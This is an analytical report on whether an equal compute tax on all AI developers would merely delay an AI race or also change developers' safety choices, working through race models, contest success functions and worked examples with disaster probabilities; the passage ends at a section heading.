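# Equal compute taxes on all AI developers: delay without a change in safety choices

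## The neutrality argument and the parts of a race model

A compute tax is a levy on the computing power that companies use to build and run AI systems. It can fall on chips, data centres, electricity or rented cloud time. A symmetric compute tax raises the price of compute by the same proportion for every developer. Economists and AI researchers study competition between developers with race models, small mathematical games in which each developer wants to finish a powerful system first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. According to the neutrality argument, a symmetric tax only delays the race, because it slows every developer without changing their relative positions and so gives none of them a reason to be more or less careful.

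### Pacing and taxing in 2026

This question connects two debates from 2026, one of which is about slowing AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. The essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. None of these steps is a tax. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms.

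The usual obstacle to slowing AI development is that no developer wants to go first. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had conceded by July that no lab can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An equal tax seems to avoid this problem because it slows every developer at once.

The other debate, over taxing AI, is mostly about money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists levies on data centres, chips, cloud computing and tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Their aims range from raising public revenue to discouraging layoffs. Virginia has approved the first statewide tax in the United States on data centres' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Senator Ron Wyden wants a federal excise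 tax on data centres (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). The blogger Bayesian Investor defends a temporary compute tax as a way to pay for a safety net, and considers slower adoption of robots only a "minor bonus".

According to ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), some of the largest proponents of a compute tax hope it would slow AI and give workers and policymakers time to adjust. The most developed proposal of this kind, in felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, is for an asymmetric tax. It would apply to the compute that companies use for research and development above a threshold, at a rate that rises with the amount, so the largest developers would pay proportionally more.

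Real taxes would probably be asymmetric in other ways too. ITIF objects that an American compute tax would push investment abroad, which implies that some developers would escape it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that well-resourced firms would win exemptions and credits. The symmetric tax is therefore an idealisation. It is still the right place to start, because if even a perfectly symmetric tax changes how much care developers take, there is no reason to expect an asymmetric one to be neutral.

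### The argument in four steps

1. The tax multiplies every developer's cost of compute by the same number, the price factor *k*. A 25 percent tax gives *k* = 1.25.
2. All developers therefore slow down alike.
3. Their relative positions stay as they were, and so do their chances of winning.
4. Safety choices depend only on relative positions, so these stay as they were too.

A tax is neutral if it leaves developers' safety choices unchanged. The only effect of a neutral tax is a uniform delay, so every developer reaches each level of capability later, but in the same order and with the same chance of winning.

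The neutrality argument is a deduction from race models, not a named theorem. Parts of it appear separately in other writing. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes a negotiated slowdown in which "everyone slows together" and no signatory gives up much relative position. Amodei similarly says that coordinated pacing would come "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Neither is about a tax or infers that precautions would stay the same.

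The closest formal counterpart to the neutrality argument is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In that paper's model, a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize depend only on differences in arrival dates, so no lab's odds would change if every lab arrived a month earlier. This result covers an equal shift in all labs' dates but not safety choices, which Gan fixes by assumption.

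The claim about safety choices most needs support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in a two-player race where unsafe moves brought faster progress but raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Players who had fallen behind took more risk, which is some evidence that relative position matters. But the argument works only if relative position is the *only* thing that matters, and the experiment cannot establish that.

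### A race between two developers

An invented race between two developers, Alder and Birch, illustrates the argument. Alder spends 12 billion dollars a year on compute, including the tax, and Birch spends 8 billion. At a dollar per unit, Alder gets 12 billion units and Birch gets 8 billion. Compute produces capability, which is the race's measure of how far a developer's AI has advanced. In this example, a developer that takes no precautions gets one unit of capability from each unit of compute.

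A developer's safety choice is its level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so one with *s* = 0.6 keeps only 40 percent of the capability that its compute could have produced. If that developer wins, its system is safe with probability 0.6. If the system is unsafe, there is a disaster and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize worth *V* and the loser gets nothing.

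A contest rule turns capabilities into chances of winning. Here each developer's chance is its share of the total capability, the same rule that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use. It makes the race a ratio contest: multiply everyone's capability by one number and the chances do not move. Alder's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that its system is safe, times the prize:

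$$\frac{12(1-s_A)}{12(1-s_A)+8(1-s_B)}\times s_A\times V$$

Birch's payoff has the same form with the roles swapped. A developer that takes more care raises the chance of a safe system but lowers its own chance of winning.

An equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, in full) is a pair of safety choices from which neither developer gains by departing alone. In this race it lies at about *s* = 0.69 for Alder and 0.64 for Birch. Alder wins 56 percent of the time, and the probability of disaster is 33 percent. Suppose Alder cuts its care to 0.60. Its chance of winning rises from 56 to 63 percent, but its chance of winning *safely* falls from 38.9 to 37.5 percent, so cutting corners does not pay. (The high levels of care come from the crude safety rule and are no guide to real companies.)

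In equilibrium, each developer's care equals 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the rival's chance of winning. A developer gains more by skimping on safety when its rival is more likely to win. *q* is the only variable in the formula, so safety choices in this race depend only on relative positions.

If both developers keep their outlays the same under the 25 percent tax, Alder's 12 billion dollars buys 9.6 billion units and Birch's 8 billion buys 6.4 billion. In the payoff formula, the 12 and the 8 are each divided by *k*, which cancels for a tax of any size. Each pair of safety choices therefore has the same payoffs as before, so the equilibrium choices are still 0.69 and 0.64, and Alder still wins 56 percent of the time. The tax changes only the timing. If capability builds up steadily, Alder takes five years to reach a level that would have taken four.

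The neutrality argument depends on the contest rule, however. The tax cuts Alder's lead in capability before precautions from 4 billion units to 3.2 billion. In a difference contest, where the chance of winning depends on the gap in capability rather than the ratio, a smaller lead means a smaller chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses such a rule, with the frontrunner's chance rising along an S-shaped curve as its lead grows.

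### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Someone who calls an equal tax neutral might mean that it does not change the chances of winning, that it does not change safety choices, or that it does not change the probability of disaster. A tax can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another.

An equal rise in the price of compute can change developers' safety choices without changing their chances of winning. Two identical developers each win half the time, whatever compute costs. Jensen and colleagues study this case, with compute as an input to both safety and performance. They find that more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if scaling up both uses of compute together would have made systems less safe. Otherwise it makes a safe outcome less likely or, in the borderline case, leaves its likelihood unchanged.

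The probability of disaster can also change while safety choices stay the same, if the chances of winning shift between a careful developer and a careless one. Suppose one developer's care is fixed at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5. If the careful one wins 60 percent of the time, the probability of disaster is 26 percent. If each wins half the time, it is 30 percent.

In the case that matters most for policy, the labs' chances of winning and their safety choices stay the same, but the probability of disaster still changes. Gan calculates how large this effect could be for three labs that each put 5 percent of their compute into safety research and each have a one-in-three chance at the prize. If they race, they pass through the dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule cuts every lab's capability research but leaves the safety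 share and the odds unchanged, the same passage takes 69 months and the probability is 6 percent. The risk is lower because safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes each later level of capability less dangerous.

That comparison is limited because Gan's common rule restricts research directly and is far harsher than any plausible tax. The 75 percent is also an input to an illustrative scenario. The calculation assumes a fixed safety share, so it is not evidence that labs would keep the share there if they were free to choose.

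Alder and Birch are free to choose how careful to be, but a small addition to their race gives the same kind of result. Suppose a safe ending also requires the world's general defences to hold, whoever wins, and that the extra year of delay raises the probability of this from 0.8 to 0.9. That probability multiplies both developers' payoffs, just as the prize does, so it doesn't change their choices. The tax is therefore neutral in its effect on safety choices, but it still lowers the overall probability of disaster from 46 to 40 percent.

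So a proof that an equal tax leaves precautions unchanged would not refute the case for pacing. Amodei's argument depends on what researchers could do with an extra year or two, which can be valuable even if no developer becomes more cautious. The proof also would not show that delay helps. If safety knowledge did not grow in Gan's model, slower development would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems.

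### What the argument assumes

The cancellation in the Alder and Birch story looks robust because the story leaves so much out. Four assumptions do most of the work.

The prize, *V*, is exogenous, meaning that neither the tax nor the developers' choices can change what the winner gains over the loser. In the story, even a shrinking prize would not change safety choices, because *V* multiplies every payoff. It would change them if a disaster caused developers a loss beyond the forgone prize, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. A smaller prize would then weigh less against the same loss, making caution more attractive.

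*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns each team its capability at random, so developers do not choose it. This assumption is known as a fixed capability draw. The story of Alder and Birch gets a similar effect by holding their spending fixed. Real developers can respond to a higher price by spending more or less, and they need not all respond in the same way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the Armstrong model, describes capability as the speed a firm can manage given its "talent, money, and other resources", and a compute tax reduces how much compute that money buys.

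The model assumes that safety does not depend on the amount of compute, so Alder's care of 0.69 gives the same protection whether Alder has 12 billion units or 9.6 billion. If safety research needs compute, the tax makes precautions more expensive as well as capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, more resources per firm always bring faster arrival but can raise or lower the risk of doom. A tax that shrinks every firm's resources would therefore delay arrival, but it could also move the risk in either direction.

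Finally, the neutrality argument assumes that no other relevant process advances independently of the developers. A compute tax would delay developers without slowing such a process, so the process would be further along when they reached a given capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed whatever the firms do.

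## From a higher compute price to lower capability: equal subtraction or equal division

Alder and Birch got one unit of capability from each unit of compute. Researchers seldom measure AI progress that way. On the scales they do use, an equal tax can look like an equal subtraction from each developer's capability or an equal division of it.

Suppose again that each developer spends a fixed sum on compute, so the tax divides every developer's compute by *k*. Later, the report considers developers that choose how much to spend. The tax's effect on capability depends on how capability grows with compute.

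### Two links from compute to capability

Capability might be the logarithm of compute, *C*, so that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The tax then subtracts the same amount from every developer's score:

$$a=\log C \quad\longrightarrow\quad a=\log C-\log k$$

Or capability might be a power of compute, so that every doubling multiplies the score by the same factor. The tax then divides every score by the same number:

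$$a=C^{\alpha} \quad\longrightarrow\quad a=\frac{C^{\alpha}}{k^{\alpha}}$$

If capability is the logarithm of compute, a 25 percent tax subtracts about a third of a doubling from every score. If capability is the square root of compute (α = 1/2), the tax divides every score by 1.12.

There is evidence for both links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability index. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that this index correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute. The evidence for a power law comes from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long people take to do them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared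 larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training algorithms barely differ between sizes. They found that time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. They don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the curve flattened somewhat at the top.

These findings are compatible. Ho and colleagues found that their index rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so one extra point on the index means a horizon about 40 times as long. A tax that subtracts the same number of points from every developer's index therefore divides every developer's horizon by the same factor, and the two descriptions are equivalent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of a gap to mean anything. In a race,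 only the contest rule gives the size of a gap a meaning.

### Two families of contest rule

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set out the two main families. In the ratio form, the first developer's chance of winning is

$$p_1=\frac{a_1^{m}}{a_1^{m}+a_2^{m}}$$

In the difference form, also known as the logit form, it is

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(a_2-a_1)}}=\frac{e^{\lambda a_1}}{e^{\lambda a_1}+e^{\lambda a_2}}$$

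The numbers *m* and λ determine how decisive a lead is, and λ is the contest's sensitivity. Multiplying both capabilities by the same number leaves the chances unchanged in the ratio form, as does adding the same number to both in the difference form.

Hirshleifer thought economists had neglected the difference form. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its rival commits anything, yet countries sometimes surrender and keep something. An army also gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, and the difference form is steepest when the two sides are equal. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit near-ideal battlefields, with full information and nowhere to hide, and the difference form to suit messier conflicts.

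It is not obvious which description fits an AI race, but the way luck affects performance may be a better guide. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys derivations in which each contestant's performance combines effort with chance. Given a suitable distribution of luck in each case, the difference form follows if chance adds to effort, and the ratio form follows if chance multiplies it. So a lucky breakthrough that makes any system 30 percent better suggests the ratio form, while one that adds a fixed number of points suggests the difference form.

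The two forms also have an axiomatic basis, which Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, supplied. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, restate the basic axioms:

- The chances of winning sum to one.
- A contestant that does more has a better chance.
- If some contestants drop out, the odds among the rest stay the same.
- Those odds do not depend on what the absent contestants did.

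Skaperdas also required contestants who make the same effort to have the same chance. Together, these axioms imply that each contestant's chance is its share of a total:

$$p_i=\frac{f(a_i)}{\sum_j f(a_j)}$$

Here *f* is some increasing function, and one more axiom determines its form. If the chances must stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by a common number, *f* must be a power function, which gives the ratio form. If they must stay the same when a common amount is added to everyone's effort, *f* must be an exponential, which gives the difference form. The derivation needs at least three contestants. Yu (2026) notes in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that with only two, other formulas can satisfy the same axioms.

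*New contest success functions* (2014) characterises rules between the two families by mixing the two invariance axioms. There is no general reason to expect an equal tax to be neutral under these rules.

### The four combinations

In this example, a leader has 400 units of compute and a follower has 100, and a 25 percent tax cuts these to 320 and 80. The example leaves out precautions for now. The table gives logarithmic capability in doublings and uses the square root as the power law. Both ratio contests have *m* = 1. The sensitivity of the difference contest over logarithms is set so that each extra doubling multiplies the leader's odds by 1.41. The difference contest over square roots has a sensitivity of 0.1.

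| Capability | Contest rule | Scores before tax | Scores after tax | Leader's chance of winning | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Difference | 8.64 and 6.64 | 8.32 and 6.32 | 66.7% before and after | Yes |
| Logarithm | Ratio | 8.64 and 6.64 | 8.32 and 6.32 | 56.5% to 56.8% | No, favours the leader |
| Square root | Ratio | 20 and 10 | 17.9 and 8.9 | 66.7% before and after | Yes |
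| Square root | Difference | 20 and 10 | 17.9 and 8.9 | 73.1% to 71.0% | No, favours the follower |

The tax is neutral when it doesn't change the quantity that decides the contest, which is the gap between scores in a difference contest and their ratio in a ratio contest. With logarithms, the gap stays at two doublings, so the tax is neutral in a difference contest. With square roots, the leader still has twice the follower's score, so the tax is neutral in a ratio contest. But the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.9, which in a difference contest lowers the leader's chance of winning by about two percentage points.

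The two neutral cases are the same model in different notation. Put the natural logarithm of compute into the difference form:

$$\frac{e^{\lambda\ln C_1}}{e^{\lambda\ln C_1}+e^{\lambda\ln C_2}}=\frac{C_1^{\lambda}}{C_1^{\lambda}+C_2^{\lambda}}$$

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves a ratio contest in compute with the old sensitivity as its exponent. Jia and colleagues describe the two forms as equivalent up to a logarithmic transformation.

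Skaperdas's result allows a stronger conclusion. Each developer's chance of winning can be written directly as a function of everyone's compute, leaving out capability. An equal tax multiplies everyone's compute by the same number, 1/*k*. If the basic axioms hold and no such tax changes the odds, the race must be a ratio contest in compute. So someone who defends neutrality by saying that capability is logarithmic in compute, or follows a power law, must also show that the odds depend on capability in a way that makes the race such a contest.

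Combining logarithms with a ratio contest is probably a modelling mistake, because the result depends on the unit of compute. If we count compute in hundreds of units, the same developers have 4 and 1, which is two doublings and zero, so the leader is certain to win even before the tax. A ratio of two scores is meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero, and Ho and colleagues' capability index doesn't have one either. The index fits the data equally well if a constant is added to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, and they set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, for convenience.

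A difference contest over a power law is a more serious possibility. For instance, customers might care about the absolute gap between the lengths of tasks that two systems can complete.

### Board games as ratio contests

Researchers can look for ratio contests in compute by training board-game players with different amounts of it and matching them against each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex. Over the range where more training helped, a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. That toy game is a ratio contest with an exponent of 1.

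Strength in such games is usually measured by Elo rating, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain that Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength. Multiplying every player's strength by a constant therefore only adds a constant to every rating. If ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength is a power of compute. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, so a player with four times its opponent's compute would win about 68 percent of the time. They calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data and cannot explain the difference. The size of the exponent does not matter for neutrality, provided all players share it.

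Similar results have appeared outside board games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) treats each single-agent task as a match that the agent with the higher return wins, and fits Elo as a straight line in the logarithm of compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) notes that an agent that only makes more independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, which is again an exponent of 1.

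This evidence concerns matches between trained systems and does not establish that companies compete for customers or strategic power by the same rule. The rule also breaks down near the ceiling of any capability that has one. In games, Jones's curves flatten once a player approaches perfect play. In the middle of the range, a 25 percent tax would lower every player's rating by about 48 Elo points and leave their odds against each other unchanged. But a leader with more compute than perfect play requires could lose nothing, while a follower still well below perfect play would lose the full 48 points.

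Unequal exponents also break neutrality. Rai and Sarin show that contestants can differ in how effectively they use their inputs, but that scaling every input equally leaves the odds unchanged only if it scales every contestant's effective investment equally. Suppose the leader's capability rises as compute to the power 0.6 and the follower's as compute to the power 0.5. A 25 percent tax then cuts the leader's odds by about 2 percent. Fogelson and colleagues cite work suggesting that much algorithmic progress raises the exponent, so developers with different secret algorithms could have different exponents. But Whitfill and colleagues found fairly similar slopes in both of their model families. The effect looks small for a moderate tax.

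A tax could make head starts matter more. Yu gives an example in which each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to its effort plus one, so even a contestant who does nothing has some chance. With efforts of 2, 1 and 0, the strongest contestant wins half the time. If everyone's effort doubles, its chance rises to five-ninths. A tax that halves everyone's compute would have the opposite effect. It would give more weight to advantages that do not come from taxed compute, such as an existing customer base, and help whoever has most of them.

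### From the odds to the level of care

An equal tax that changes the odds will usually change safety choices too, but it can also change them while the odds stay at fifty-fifty.

Take two identical developers with 400 units of compute each. Capability is the square root of compute, and the contest is the difference contest with sensitivity 0.1. Care works as it did for Alder and Birch, with precautions using up a share *s* of compute. Working out each developer's best choice gives an equilibrium in which

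$$s^2=4k(1-s)$$

The tax raises both developers' choice of *s* from 0.83 to 0.85 and lowers the probability of disaster from 17 to 15 percent, so the neutrality argument fails here. Dividing every score by a common number has the same effect as lowering the contest's sensitivity. A developer that skimps on safety gains a smaller advantage than before, so it skimps less.

With logarithmic capability and a difference contest, the tax is neutral only if precautions use a share *s* of *compute*. A developer's score is then log *C* + log(1 − *s*), and the tax subtracts the same amount whatever its level of care. If precautions instead take a share of the *score*, the tax subtracts less from a more careful developer, which keeps a smaller fraction of its score. The tax then reduces how much score a developer gives up by taking more care, so it is no longer neutral. With power-law capability and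 a ratio contest, the tax cancels in both cases.

### When the race scores arrival dates

In some models, developers' odds of winning depend on when they finish. In the contest that Gan uses, "only differences in arrival dates matter", and among Skaperdas's rules only the difference form has that property. An equal tax doesn't change the odds in this contest if it delays every developer by the same number of months. Whether it does depends on how compute grows.

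Suppose a developer reaches a milestone once its compute reaches a certain level, and every developer's compute doubles every six months. A 25 percent tax then delays each developer by 1.9 months, however far ahead or behind it is. The gaps between arrival dates stay the same, and so do the odds.

Suppose that compute does not grow and capability builds up steadily, as it did for Alder and Birch. Leaving precautions aside, a capability level that takes Alder four years takes Birch six. The tax lengthens these times to 5 and 7.5 years, so Alder's lead grows from 24 months to 30. In Gan's calibration, a year's head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.5, so Alder's chance of winning rises from 86 to 90 percent. But in a difference contest over capability, the same tax would favour Birch.

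Therefore, a tax that rescales the race is neutral only if the contest rule gives the same result with and without that particular rescaling, at every level of care the developers might choose.

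## Races in which capability is dealt by chance

Armstrong and colleagues released their model of an AI race in 2013 and published it in *AI and Society* in 2016, and much later work builds on it. Chance determines each team's capability, so teams choose only how careful to be. The model has no spending to tax, so we have to assume how a compute tax would change teams' capabilities. Two plausible assumptions leave safety choices unchanged, while a third, equally plausible, makes the race more dangerous.

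### Score, enmity and the spread of capabilities

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is

$$\text{score}=c-s$$

The highest score always wins, however small the lead, so this is a difference contest without luck. As with Alder and Birch, the winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and the losers' precautions have no effect.

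A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a firm regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

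The other important number is μ. Dropping every precaution adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so μ is the spread of capabilities relative to the most a team can gain by giving up safety. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can make up its whole disadvantage by giving up half a unit of safety. If μ is 5, skimping on safety rarely makes up for a poor draw, so teams have little reason to do it.

### How much care teams take

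The equilibrium depends on what teams know about capabilities when they choose their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues work through three cases.

In the **no-information** case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Every team is then in the same position, so all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

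Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the gain is *es* times the extra chance. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal:

$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

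If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A more capable team can take more care and still compete, so safety is now a function *s*(*x*). Armstrong and colleagues assume that the score still rises with capability, so the most capable team wins. A team with capability *x* wins if all its rivals have lower capability, which has probability (*x*/μ)^(*n*−1).

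If the team lowers its safety by ε, it also beats any rival whose capability is higher by up to ε/(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain equal to the cost, as before, gives

$$\frac{e\,s(x)\,(n-1)\,x^{n-2}}{(1-s'(x))\,\mu^{n-1}}=\left(\frac{x}{\mu}\right)^{n-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad e(n-1)\,s(x)=x\,(1-s'(x))$$

A straight line through zero solves this equation:

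$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1}$$

To find the probability of disaster, average the winner's risk over the possible values of the highest capability. When μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, so that no team reaches complete safety, the result is

$$\int_0^{\mu}\left(1-\frac{x}{en-e+1}\right)\frac{n\,x^{n-1}}{\mu^{n}}\,dx=1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$$

**Public information.** Every team knows every capability. Only the gap Δ between the top two now matters. The second team can overtake a leader whose safety is *s* by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That would be worth *s* − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as *es* is no larger than Δ, so the most care the leader can afford is

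$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Alder draws 0.9 and Birch draws 0.6, with an enmity of 1. Alder can afford a safety level of 0.3. Birch could then drop every precaution and still only draw level. If Alder were any more careful, Birch could win while keeping a little safety, and would try to.

The gap between the top two teams averages μ/(*n* + 1), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is below *e*. For larger μ, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the formula has another term.

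With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent without information and 66.7 percent in each of the other two cases. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest and presented this as an example of harmful information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later qualified that result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, and states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

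Collecting a compute tax requires measuring each developer's compute. If those figures became public, teams that had known only their own capability would learn everyone else's. In the two-team race with μ = 1, this would leave the probability of disaster unchanged at an enmity of 1, but lower it from 55.6 to 41.7 percent at an enmity of 0.5.

### Three ways for the tax to enter

The payoffs in this model include no costs. Adding a tax bill to them would not change how teams behave, because chance fixes each team's compute and a team would owe the same tax whatever precautions it took. The tax can therefore change behaviour only by changing the scores.

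If capability is the logarithm of compute, the tax **subtracts the same amount from every capability**. As in any difference contest, this leaves the result unchanged whatever precautions the teams take, so the tax is neutral in all three information cases. In the private-information formula, a team with a lower *x* takes less care, but the tax doesn't lower *x*, because *x* is the distance from the bottom of the range of possible capabilities and the tax lowers the bottom by the same amount.

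A 25 percent tax multiplies every capability by 0.8 if capability is proportional to compute, but it doesn't change the speed gained by skimping on safety. Capabilities now range only from 0 to 0.8μ, while complete safety still slows a developer by 1. Alder's capability falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and Birch's from 0.6 to 0.48, so the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24. With public information, Alder can then take less care, because its lead is smaller and precautions slow it as much as before.

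The table gives the probability of disaster before and after such a tax, for two teams and μ = 1.

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 60% | 66.7% to 73.3% | 66.7% to 73.3% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 20% | 55.6% to 64.4% | 41.7% to 49.5% |

The jump from 0 to 20 percent is striking. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams without information are only just willing to be completely safe, and the tax pushes them below that point. With no information or public information, the probability of disaster depends only on μ/*e* for a given number of teams, so this tax does as much harm as a 25 percent increase in enmity. (A tax that shrinks the prize might also change enmity, which is a separate matter.)

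The damage is smaller if capability responds less strongly to compute. If capability is the square root of compute, the tax multiplies capability by 0.89, and the probability of disaster without information rises from 50 to 55 percent. The tax does no damage at μ = 3 and an enmity of 1 if the two teams have no information, because they choose complete safety both before and after it. With public information they choose less than complete safety, and the tax raises the probability of disaster from about 30 to 36 percent.

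*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes the same mechanism without a tax. When μ falls, firms are closer in capability and face more pressure to cut safety spending.

If the tax multiplies the whole score by 0.8, the gap between Alder and Birch still shrinks to 0.24. But complete safety now lowers a score by only 0.8, so Alder can still raise its safety level to 0.3 before losing its lead. Every combination of safety levels gives the same ranking of scores as before, and the tax is neutral in all three information cases.

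A single rule covers all of these results. Suppose that after the tax a team's score is α*c* − β*s*, plus or minus some constant. The teams then behave as they would in an untaxed race with a spread of

$$\mu'=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The tax is neutral if it reduces the spread of capabilities and the cost of safety in the same proportion. If it reduces the spread more, teams become less careful, unless they already had more than enough incentive to choose complete safety.

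### What a team saves by skimping

The middle version taxes capability but not the gains from skimping on precautions. Whether that is realistic depends on which resources precautions use up.

Multiplying the whole score makes sense when skimping on safety frees resources that go into taxed compute. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, spends part of it on safety staff and outside auditors, and buys compute with the rest. Before the tax, cancelling a billion-dollar safety programme buys a billion units of compute. After a 25 percent tax, it buys 800 million. The tax therefore reduces the gain from skimping by the same proportion as the rest of the score.

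The more dangerous version applies when precautions reduce capability by a fixed amount. Some restrictions might lower a system's performance by the same number of points however much compute went into it. A fixed set of safety tests might also need the same number of units of compute at any price. Cancelling the tests would then free as many units as before the tax, and those units would give a larger advantage against a rival that now has less compute. So we need to know whether safety work uses less compute when the price rises, not only that the compute it uses is taxed.

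The tax can also make teams more careful. Suppose the score is the date on which a team finishes, and complete safety requires a year of testing. If compute doesn't grow, a 25 percent tax stretches the gaps between teams by 25 percent, as it did for Alder and Birch, but the testing still takes a year, so the leader has more time to spare. The effect is the same as raising μ from 1 to 1.25. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster falls from 50 to 37.5 percent without information and from 66.7 to 58.7 percent with public information.

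I doubt any of these versions is right for every precaution a developer takes. Real developers give up money, compute, performance and time for safety, so a tax could increase some precautions and reduce others. The model is still useful because it reduces the question to a single ratio.

### Adding luck to the race

Multiplying the whole score is neutral here only because the highest score is certain to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds luck to a similar race between two states. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which raises its score by 0.15 but carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The S-shaped contest rule then turns the capability gap, which combines factors such as computing power and research progress, into each state's chance of winning.

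In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), the paper's formulas imply that a state will match its rival's pause only if it thinks losing control of the AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If a tax multiplies both the capability gap and the boost from racing by 0.8, this threshold falls to 1.3, and the threshold for pausing while the rival races falls from 8.9 to 5.6. As in the earlier difference contest between two identical developers, shrinking the scores makes skimping on safety less rewarding, so both states are more willing to pause. This agrees with Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads produce larger chances of victory.

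The harmful version of the tax, which reduces only the capability gap, also has different effects in this model. It changes nothing between equals. When one state starts with a lead of 0.2, the laggard's threshold for matching a pause falls slightly, from 3.6 to 3.3, because the laggard is now likelier to win without racing and so has less to gain by racing. The leader has more reason to race than before, but would still match a pause at any level of cost. Armstrong and colleagues' result that closer races are more dangerous therefore depends partly on their assumptions that the top score always wins and that teams can adjust their safety by small amounts.

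### People in an idealised race

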